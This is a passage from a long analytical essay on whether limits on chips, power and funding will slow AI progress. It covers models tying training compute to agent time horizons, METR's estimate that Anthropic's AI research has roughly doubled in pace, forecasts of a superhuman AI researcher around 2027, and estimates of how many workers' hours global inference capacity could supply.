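Some analysts expect trouble sooner. Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026) suggests that the big cloud companies could be heading for "a financial stumble, if not a fall". It compares 2026 revenue growth of 15.5% at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft with planned capital spending growth of 80%. Those percentages exaggerate the problem, because the four companies' revenue is much larger than their capital spending, so even a small percentage increase in revenue is a lot of money. Cash flow is a better test, and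 it supports the sceptics more strongly. The investment bank Jefferies expects AI spending to take 92% of operating cash flow this year, up from 41% in 2023, and warns of overinvestment, according to New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026).

The warnings from ASML and TSMC are weaker evidence of a slowdown. Both companies say they can't meet demand, but chip sales grew 2.5-fold a year through the packaging shortage and then the memory shortage. Memory is sold out through 2027 and new logic factories open in 2027 and 2028, so supply will probably keep growth from rising much above its present rate but not stop it. A shortage of funding is more likely to cause a fall, and the funding gap starts to look hard to fill in 2028.

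Even a sharp fall in chip spending would leave the world with more computing power than before. If chip sales, measured in computing power, have been growing 2.5-fold a year, the past year's sales make up 60% of all the computing power ever sold. Suppose spending then halves while a dollar buys 49% more computing power. The next year's sales would be about three-quarters of the previous year's, and total computing power would still grow by about 45%, compared with 150% on the present trend.

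## If computing growth slows, does capability growth slow too?

The computing used in the largest training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, but before 2030 that growth will probably have to slow towards the rate of chip supply, which grows 2.5-fold a year. The effect on AI capability depends on where better algorithms come from. If researchers find them mainly by running experiments on chips, a chip slowdown would reduce both the growth of training runs and the rate at which algorithms improve. If better algorithms come mainly from thinking, and AI systems can do that thinking, progress could continue with much less new hardware.

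### From compute growth to horizon growth

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker work out the first possibility in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that an agent's 50% time horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute, or training compute *C* times an algorithmic multiplier *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

It helps to measure growth by the logarithm of the yearly multiple, because logarithms turn products into sums. A quantity that quadruples each year then grows at ln 4, or 1.39, and one that doubles grows at ln 2, or 0.69. In these terms:

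growth in *Y* = γ × (growth in *C* + growth in *A*)

The exponent γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

Their next equation is a standard economic model of how researchers produce ideas, with *E* for the computation spent on experiments:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

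Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. More experiments raise it, and past discoveries lower it, because researchers find the easy ideas first. The rate stays steady only if *E*^λ and *A*^β grow equally fast, which means:

growth in *A* = (λ/β) × growth in *E*

If a developer stopped adding experimental compute, each improvement would take longer to find than the last. If compute growth changed, algorithmic progress would get halfway to its new rate within months.

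If training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's research compute, both grow at the same rate *g*, and the pieces combine into:

growth in *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*

Time horizons and research compute both grew at steady rates up to 2025. Within this model, that can happen only if γ is constant, though in principle γ could change as models get larger. When γ is constant, growth in the horizon is proportional to growth in compute.

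Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and the horizon doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. Effective compute must then be growing 13.7-fold a year, with algorithms contributing a factor of 3.4. If compute growth falls to twofold a year, every growth rate in the model halves, because ln 2 is half of ln 4.

| Yearly growth | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4× | 2× |
| Algorithmic progress | 3.4× | 1.85× |
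| Effective compute | 13.7× | 3.7× |
| Time horizon | 3.3× | 1.8× |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 7 months | 14 months |

If compute growth slowed only from fourfold to 2.5-fold, the rate at which chip supply grows, the doubling time would lengthen to between 10 and 11 months.

### A test on Llama and Qwen

Any two quantities that grow steadily will look proportional, whether or not one causes the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for evidence outside the historical trends. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes, which the developers trained with the same methods but very different amounts of computation. If γ is constant, plotting horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

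The researchers measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores. They fitted one common slope to 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of training compute, letting each combination of model family and benchmark start at its own level. The slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (shared-slope *R*² = 0.906).

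The line levels off at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained all the Llama sizes on the same text, so the largest model had less text per weight than it could have used. To correct for this, the researchers calculated how much computation an ideally balanced model would have needed to predict text equally well. The fit improved to 0.949, but some of the bend remained, and a curve with diminishing returns fitted better, at 0.972.

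This is decent evidence that training compute lengthens horizons in a regular way, though Whitfill and colleagues don't call it decisive. The test holds algorithms fixed, which makes the comparison clean. But it therefore can't show whether algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, which is the other half of the argument and the part people dispute.

### How long the delays could be

Whitfill and colleagues estimated the effect of a slowdown using OpenAI's own forecasts of its computing budget, in which growth continues at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate. Agents would then reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 if compute growth continued. They would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than a simple extrapolation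 of the past trend predicts.

Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the doublings happen after growth has slowed. If each doubling takes 14 months instead of 7, a milestone three doublings away slips by 21 months and one six doublings away slips by 42. An 80% horizon about a tenth as long as the 50% horizon needs more than three extra doublings to reach the same task length, so more of its growth happens in the slow period. Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays further. When the researchers used the bent curve instead of the straight line, the delay to one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

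The projection's dates are outdated, because METR's later estimate has horizons doubling every 131 days for models released since 2023, much faster than the projection's seven months. Under the theory, if γ is constant, horizon growth can accelerate for long only if compute growth also accelerates, and training compute growth has not accelerated by that much. Either γ has risen, perhaps because of reasoning models, or something besides compute is now driving algorithmic progress.

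### The assumption about research labour

The proportional result depends on the main model's assumption that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. Research labour, whether human or AI, is therefore never the constraint. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI ever faster without additional chips.

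An appendix also accounts for researchers, using an estimate for OpenAI that gives labour about two-thirds of the weight in research and experimental compute one-third. Halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% when researchers are left out. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff was growing only 1.6-fold a year, but AI systems that do research also count as labour, and their number and skill can grow much faster.

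By the same equation, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to keep the horizon on its old trend. No company can hire at that rate for long. Whether it could use AI to stay on trend depends partly on how well labour can replace experiments, which economists describe with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is high, researchers with fewer chips can compensate by choosing experiments more carefully, but if it is low, extra researchers mostly wait for results.

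The table shows how total research effort would change if labour grew tenfold and experimental compute stayed the same. It assumes that the two inputs start with equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10× labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3× | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2× | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× |
| 0.2 | 1.2× | 1.2× |

The appendix uses an elasticity of 1. Below 1, a shortage of compute puts a ceiling on progress however good AI researchers become. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that recent progress has ruled out the strongest version of this view, which some economists have endorsed. Labour has grown quickly and compute growth hasn't accelerated, yet progress has roughly doubled in speed. On the second-lowest row, research effort could never more than double, which would already be too little, since overall progress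 also depends on training compute. (The ceiling would be higher if labour had more weight to begin with.)

Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck somewhat later, and has always considered this the most plausible form of the argument. A researcher working ten times as fast may get by with the current number of experiments by choosing them better, but at a hundred times the speed, they may have already exhausted those gains.

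Another concern is that many algorithmic improvements work only at large scale. If the estimate that 88% of efficiency gains depend on scale holds for frontier models, AI researchers couldn't make up for a chip shortage with better algorithms, because the improvements they need would bring little benefit at the scale their chips allowed.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on AI labour comes from a study of one company, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.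 METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The public estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

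With models from all developers included, the figure drops to 1.4. METR offers two explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Unreleased models also matter a good deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no change in the underlying rate, and that the internal ones make this reading untenable. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

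METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This is evidence against the strict proportional model but doesn't rule it out, because faster growth in experimental compute could also speed up algorithmic progress. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw signs that it might soon.

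Outsiders can't check the central judgment. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which a reader would need to settle the argument about compute. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too.

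Anthropic's private estimates were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was just below 2, and that METR derived 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

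### How much faster the researchers must be

Doubling the overall pace of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure, having read only the public, redacted report. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so the whole acceleration has to come from algorithms. They must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times as fast allowing for uncertainty about AI's share. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, with an elasticity of 1, research effort is the square root of their product. Labour then has to rise 4- to 9-fold, the square of the acceleration in algorithmic progress.

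Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research moves faster, so keeping up the higher pace for months takes still more labour. Cotra estimates a roughly tenfold increase. Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is more useful than having ten times as many colleagues.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which fits well. But METR's May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report gives reasons to doubt such reports (METR, 2026). It found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, the wording and framing of its questions, and the difficulty people have in judging their own speed-up. Kwa (2026), also at METR, looked instead at how much code was merged. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under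 standard economic assumptions, and if the code is no worse or more verbose than before, this implies that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

The coding figure of more than double is well below tenfold, but the two can be reconciled, partly because the coding figure is only a lower bound from an earlier quarter. The tenfold figure also depends heavily on METR's central estimate. If overall progress were only 1.3 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, algorithms would have to improve about 1.5 times as fast. By Cotra's squaring rule, that would require only about 2.3 times as much labour, before allowing for harder discoveries.

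### From METR's figure to forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had a detailed model of AI research before METR's report came out. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain a simplified version with three inputs. It concerns the "automated coder", an AI good enough that the leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. If *u* is how many times faster AI makes programmers today, *U* is the value at which the automated coder arrives, and *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, then:

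months to the automated coder = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's August estimates were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5, which give about 21 months, or May 2028. The date depends heavily on *u*, which is hard to measure. If *u* were 1.04, Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound, the date would be spring 2030. If programmers were already ten times as fast in November 2026, the date would be April 2027. The full model also included other evidence, and the three forecasters' medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

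METR's report then changed the minds of Lifland and colleagues, who took it to mean that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. (AI's 80% share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.) Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, an effect that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The group now forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI.

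| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste, the skill of choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
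| Full model, keeping only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold effect now | February 2027 |

For the last row, the forecasters ran their existing model with many combinations of assumptions and discarded the runs that didn't match METR's estimate. This lets them account for AI speeding up later research, which the simple extrapolations leave out. But they are relying on runs to which the model had given a very low probability a few months earlier, and if it missed METR's result because it was badly built, filtering the runs won't fix it. They are still working out why it was wrong. When they also required the effect to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted date moved later.

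All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but such a slowdown is no longer far-fetched. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, recall that Dario Amodei urged the industry in September to improve its models more slowly.

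The methods agree, but they are less independent than they appear, since most use Anthropic's data or METR's reading of it. If the true overall acceleration is 1.3, which wouldn't surprise METR, AI's part is about 1.24. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to Mowshowitz, so there would be little reason to change any forecast.

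### A late gain from reasoning models?

The most serious alternative explanation is that reinforcement learning, rather than AI systems doing research, caused the speedup. The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on the public capabilities index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company's rate has doubled once, so the frontier as a whole has not doubled its pace twice. Nobody credited OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, which were too weak in 2024, so perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

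This fits the public data at least as well as automation does, and it would help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but its 80% guess is about why progress is still fast now. Cotra reads the report as saying that AI is now the main cause, even if something else started the acceleration. The evidence that AI became the main cause is redacted, so readers have to decide how far to trust METR's judgment.

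One unusually strong model may also be distorting the trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, matched the points quite well. This fit still shows considerable acceleration, but with so few models, the estimate depends on which line is chosen.

Davidson considers METR's report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating by itself. Dramatic forecasts tend not to separate these two claims. Even without continued acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

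### If chip growth slows

The table shows how the competing views' predictions differ if compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, as in the earlier example. For AI researchers, it starts with algorithms improving at double the previous pace, as at Anthropic, and assumes that the researchers can sustain that pace without more experimental compute. The scale-dependence row applies the 88% estimate and assumes that the gains it covers shrink in proportion to the fall in compute growth.

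| What drives algorithmic progress | Horizon doubling time before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute | 7 months | 14 months |
| Mostly gains that depend on scale | 7 months | about 13 months |
| Ideas that arrive whatever happens to compute | 7 months | 9.5 months |
| AI researchers, with few compute bottlenecks | 3.5 months | 4 months |

If compute is the bottleneck, the computation needed to reach a fixed test score should start falling more slowly within months of a chip slowdown, even at companies with excellent AI researchers. If AI researchers can replace experiments, the computation needed should keep falling as fast as before or faster. Scale-dependence would show up as new methods that help the largest runs much more than small ones. If nostalgebraist is right about Anthropic and experimental compute is still the limit, the company's doubling time would go from 3.5 months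 back to about 7.

The bottom row also depends on the most optimistic assumption about hardware, because AI systems that do research need chips to run. A company that adds less computing power can run fewer additional copies of them, unless it reduces the computing power each copy needs, and the chips running those copies can't be used for experiments.

Some of this may become clear before chip growth slows. Chip supply will probably keep growing at about its present rate through 2027, and the harder funding gap comes in 2028. If automation caused Anthropic's acceleration and its effect compounds, the company's progress should speed up again during 2027. If the cause was a late gain from reasoning models, progress should continue at roughly the new pace. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, a chip shortage in 2028 would come too late to delay the superhuman AI researcher, though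 it could still limit the pace of progress afterwards.

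## How should hardware limits enter forecasts of AI's effect on society?

A developer trains a model once, but every diagnosis, contract or software fix the model produces needs inference compute. A new capability is usually most expensive when it first appears, because only the largest models have it and they may need long reasoning or several attempts. So for a while, AI can do a task, but there are too few chips for it to do that task everywhere. Forecasts based only on benchmark scores leave out this delay.

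### How many agents the chips can run

Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The estimate combines chip sales with a new index of how well each type of chip runs finished models, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so chips better suited to this work account for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

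Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports benchmark results in which an Nvidia GB300 chip can run 57.5 agents at once and an older H200 only 1.4. Much of the 4.6-fold growth therefore comes from companies switching to newer chips, and Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated capacity directly, in tokens. It imagined all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million of them, running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights. A rack of 72 chips reads the prompts of many users, then writes their answers token by token. Reading mostly needs arithmetic and writing mostly needs memory, so a well-run rack does both at once, and the slower of the two sets the pace:

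time per batch = max(time for arithmetic, time for moving data)

For *B* users who each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back, a GB200 rack needs about 1.5*B* milliseconds for arithmetic and 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds for moving data. Loading the model's weights takes 869 of those milliseconds, whether there is one user or hundreds. Up to about 869 users, each extra user raises the rack's output. Beyond that, arithmetic takes longer than moving data, and adding users makes everyone wait longer without raising output. With 25,000-token prompts, the limit is 130 users.

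The researchers then compared this model with 111 real test runs. The chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, and other delays added 5 milliseconds per token. After these corrections, capacity depended heavily on prompt length.

| Tokens read per request (1,000 written) | Tokens written per second, all racks |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
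| 128,000 | 500 million |

The last row matters most for agents, which often have to work with a whole project at once, but it may be an underestimate. The researchers treated each request as a single exchange, whereas an agent uses the same text repeatedly and can store the results of its earlier calculations. In long conversations, these stored results fill the chips' fast memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3*, so operators have to move some of them to slower memory.

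### Is demand outgrowing supply?

Epoch AI expects capacity for a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year. Google's token volume has been growing about tenfold a year, and the newsletter Exponential View reports the same growth rate for all providers combined. The researchers conclude from this that a shortage is probably near.

The growth rates of supply and demand support that conclusion better than their present levels do. Exponential View's total of about 5 billion tokens a second includes the tokens that models read. If models read eight tokens for each one they write, they write about 560 million a second, and the racks in Epoch AI's estimate could write 36 times as many. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, demand would catch up with supply in a little over three years.

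Coding agents could use up the margin sooner. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or roughly a million written tokens per person per working day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 5 million written tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used tokens at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The upper figure assumes that everyone reaches the $300 limit. The demand figures also aren't directly comparable with the supply of 500 million in the table, because they assume that models read 25 tokens for each one they write, while the table assumes 128.

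A more basic problem with the tenfold figure is that it counts tokens companies have already served, and they can't serve more than their chips produce. If use grew tenfold while capacity for large models grew 3.4-fold, companies must have had spare chips or moved much of the work to smaller models. Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't know the size of the models behind these totals.

A little over four months later, another Epoch AI study, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), raised the opposite worry. It took projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 to 2027, converted them into a number of GB300 chips, and multiplied that by the number of agents each chip can run. It estimated that agents using the best models and working day and night would supply as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper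 model, the estimate rises to 8 billion.

If a fifth of those chips served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. But fivefold revenue growth would bring the leading developers only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, so Li and Bye think a glut is possible. Both findings can be right, because customers may want ten times as many tokens but be unwilling to pay today's price for them.

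### From chips to hours of work

A forecast of AI's effect on society needs a chain of estimates. The first is the computing power available in a given year, which is the lowest of the amounts that electricity, chip production and spending each allow. The next estimates are how that computing power is split between training and inference and, once algorithmic progress is included, what the resulting models can do. The last is how much of that capability people use, which depends on price, adoption and physical bottlenecks.

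Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total sold at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. If that was the total at the end of 2025, 2.6-fold growth gives about 40 million now, of which 25 million are new this year. As an example, the table shows how many million more each limit would allow by the end of 2028. The growth rates draw on the evidence about power, chips and money, but the ranges are judgments.

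| Limit | Assumed yearly growth | Added in 2027 | Added in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 40% to 100% more new power, used 28% to 40% more efficiently | 45–70 | 80–196 |
| Chips | 2- to 2.5-fold | 50–63 | 100–156 |
| Spending | 35% to 70% in 2027 and 0% to 70% in 2028, with 49% more computing per dollar | 50–63 | 75–160 |
| **Lowest** | | **45–63** | **75–156** |

At the low end, power is the tightest limit in 2027 and spending is the tightest in 2028, and the world finishes 2028 with 160 million H100 equivalents. At the high end, it has about 260 million. A careful forecaster would draw values at random from all three ranges and take the lowest each time, because separate ranges don't show how often at least one limit falls short. The example instead uses 200 million. If each limit had an even chance of allowing that many and the limits were independent, all three would allow it only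 one time in eight. The limits are partly linked, since money buys both chips and generators, so the true chance would be higher.

The example assumes that 40% of this computing power, or 80 million H100 equivalents, runs agents and the rest goes to training, experiments and other uses. The chips in Epoch AI's token estimate made up about 40% of the world's computing power, or roughly 6 million H100 equivalents. By that estimate, each equivalent could write about 80 tokens a second with very long prompts and 1,000 with medium ones. A frontier model is larger than Kimi, so it would write fewer. GPT-5.5 costs customers 7.5 times as much per token as Kimi, and if half of that price is profit, as Epoch AI guesses, it costs nearly four times as much to run. That lowers the range to about 20 to 270 tokens a second, and the example uses 50.

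The remaining input is how many tokens an agent writes to do what a skilled person does in an hour. Meta's figure works out at about 125,000 tokens per hour of an eight-hour day, and Apple's limit at 625,000 with Opus. These are tokens that people use alongside their own work, so they are only a rough guide to what replacing an hour of work would take. With 100,000 tokens:

weekly hours = inference chips × tokens per second × seconds in a week ÷ tokens per hour of work

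80 million × 50 × 604,800 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 24 billion hours

At 40 hours a week, that equals about 600 million full-time workers. It is near the top of Li and Bye's range for the best models, a year later and with less than half the chips. The next table varies the total computing power and the number of tokens per hour of work.

| Tokens per hour of work | 160 million H100 equivalents | 200 million | 260 million |
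|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.8 billion workers | 6.0 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 100,000 | 480 million | 600 million | 790 million |
| 1 million | 48 million | 60 million | 79 million |

The forecast varies by a factor of 100 across the range of estimates for tokens, but only by a factor of 1.6 across the range for hardware. Nobody has measured the number of tokens well for most kinds of work, so forecasters would gain more from measuring it than from refining the chip count.

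Algorithmic progress also matters more than the hardware range, at least for tasks AI can already do. *The Price of Progress* attributes a roughly threefold yearly gain to algorithms. At that rate, the same chips would do about nine times as much of today's work after two years. Companies that move to newer, larger models would trade some or all of that gain for new capabilities.

### From available hours to useful work

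Most of those 600 million workers' worth of hours may have no use. Li and Bye cite an estimate of 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. If agents can reliably do a quarter of their work by the end of 2028, that would equal 25 million full-time jobs.

Price further limits how much work agents do. Apple's $300 for 5 million tokens is $60 per million, including the cost of reading the prompts. At that price, an hour of work that takes 100,000 tokens costs $6, far below a professional's hourly wage. If it takes a million tokens, it costs $60, and many employers would do better to hire a person. If agents are worth using for half of the work they can do, and firms have adopted them for 30% of that half, they supply 3.75 million workers' worth of hours, less than 1% of what the chips could supply.

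Physical bottlenecks further reduce the effect on output. If half the time in a research project is spent growing cells in a laboratory, even instant analysis makes the project at most twice as fast. Legal approval, construction and customers' decisions cause similar delays.

In this example, there are enough chips for AI to do American office work in 2028. But a new capability that uses 10 million tokens per hour of work could replace only about 6 million workers worldwide, and each hour of work would cost $600 at current prices. For that kind of work, such as finding a difficult software flaw or proving a theorem, the shortage of inference compute determines who can use AI at all.

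Existing jobs may also be a poor guide to demand, because people find new uses for cheap work when they can get more of it. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A forecast based on the researchers' existing hours would not have predicted that growth.

### Ceilings, delays and higher prices

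A hardware limit can enter this calculation as a ceiling, a delay or a higher price, and the choice makes a large difference after 2028. With a ceiling of 200 million H100 equivalents, computing power stays at that level in 2029 however much people will pay. If every project is six months late and the total would otherwise double each year, the world has about 140 million at the end of 2028 and reaches 200 million in the middle of 2029. If the price of electricity triples, a site costs about 22% more over five years, so a fixed budget buys about 18% fewer new chips.

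A higher price also changes who uses AI. Epoch AI expects that if the best models become scarce, their price will rise and everyday users will switch to smaller ones, which are improving quickly enough to match today's best models before long. Companies would reserve the largest models for work such as coding, where a better answer justifies the cost. Anthropic has already cut customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to use its models at other times. A shortage can therefore widen the gap between rich and poor users while total use keeps growing.

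### How forecasters misuse hardware limits

Forecasters often start with the electricity data centres have now and estimate how much AI it can support. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead starts with an ambitious use of AI and estimates how much energy it would need. Its author, an engineer new to AI infrastructure, presents the model as more an exploration than a forecast. The approach can still help rule out scenarios, such as one that needs ten times the power anyone could plausibly build. But today's supply is a poor guide to whether a scenario that needs twice as much will happen.

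Taking the lowest limit is right only when the forecaster compares amounts. A calculator on a Stanford course website applies the rule to growth rates. Its default settings have chip production growing 45% a year and power for AI growing 15%, so the result can't grow faster than 15%. But at those rates, if a region had enough power for 100,000 chips and only 50,000 chips, chip production would limit growth for about three years before power became the tighter limit. The calculator also includes growth in memory speed between chip generations, which describes a single chip and not the total supply.

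Forecasters can also easily count the same limit twice. Chip sales grew 2.5-fold a year while memory was scarce, so a forecaster who extends that trend and then subtracts for the memory shortage counts the shortage twice. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Some of that fall comes from cheaper chips and lower profit margins, so multiplying it by a separate estimate of hardware progress would count the gains from cheaper chips twice.

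Substitution makes many shortages milder than they look. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The leading developers together probably used less than half. They can grow faster than the world's supply for some time by renting or buying chips that others use now. If OpenAI's computing power grew fourfold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, OpenAI's share would rise from an eighth to a half in about three years. After that, OpenAI's growth would have to slow, or nearly everyone else would have to give up their chips.

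Exponential growth cannot continue indefinitely if its inputs grow more slowly. If token use kept growing tenfold a year, it would rise 1,000-fold in three years, while capacity for large models, growing 3.4-fold a year, would rise only 39-fold. Smaller models, better software and spare chips would have to make up the remaining factor of about 25. That is possible, but a forecaster who extends the tenfold trend is assuming it will happen and should say so.

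### When AI's output pays for more AI

The example uses an assumed level of spending, but if AI makes the economy richer, people can invest more in AI. GATE, an economic model that Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues released at Epoch AI in 2025, includes this feedback. GATE stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, where "endogenous" means that the model calculates investment instead of taking it as an input.

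In the GATE model, AI can do a new set of tasks each time effective training compute passes the level those tasks require. Chips can then do those tasks alongside people. Tasks can only partly replace one another, so the ones that still need people limit total output. The model divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software. Higher output allows more investment in chips and better algorithms, which lets AI do more tasks. The model adds an extra cost for very rapid expansion to represent problems such as a shortage of factories.

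In GATE's standard simulations, economic growth rises far above historical rates well before AI can do everything. The simulations also show that it would be worthwhile to spend much more on AI than companies were spending in 2025. This second result calls for caution because GATE's investors know what AI will be able to do and what it will earn, whereas real lenders have to be persuaded and can change their minds. The results also depend on how much effective compute it would take to automate all work, which nobody knows. The model is most useful for seeing how one assumption affects the others, and much less useful for predicting dates.

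A forecast to 2028 loses little by leaving out the feedback in which AI raises world output and higher output raises spending on AI. Spending on AI is about 0.6% of world output. If AI raised world output by an extra 2% and investors kept that share the same, they would spend 2% more on AI. Spending has been growing 70% a year, so investors' willingness to devote a larger share of output to AI matters far more. The feedback would become important only after AI had added a great deal to output.

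### Were past forecasts any good?

Most of the recent forecasts of AI progress were too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and events they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

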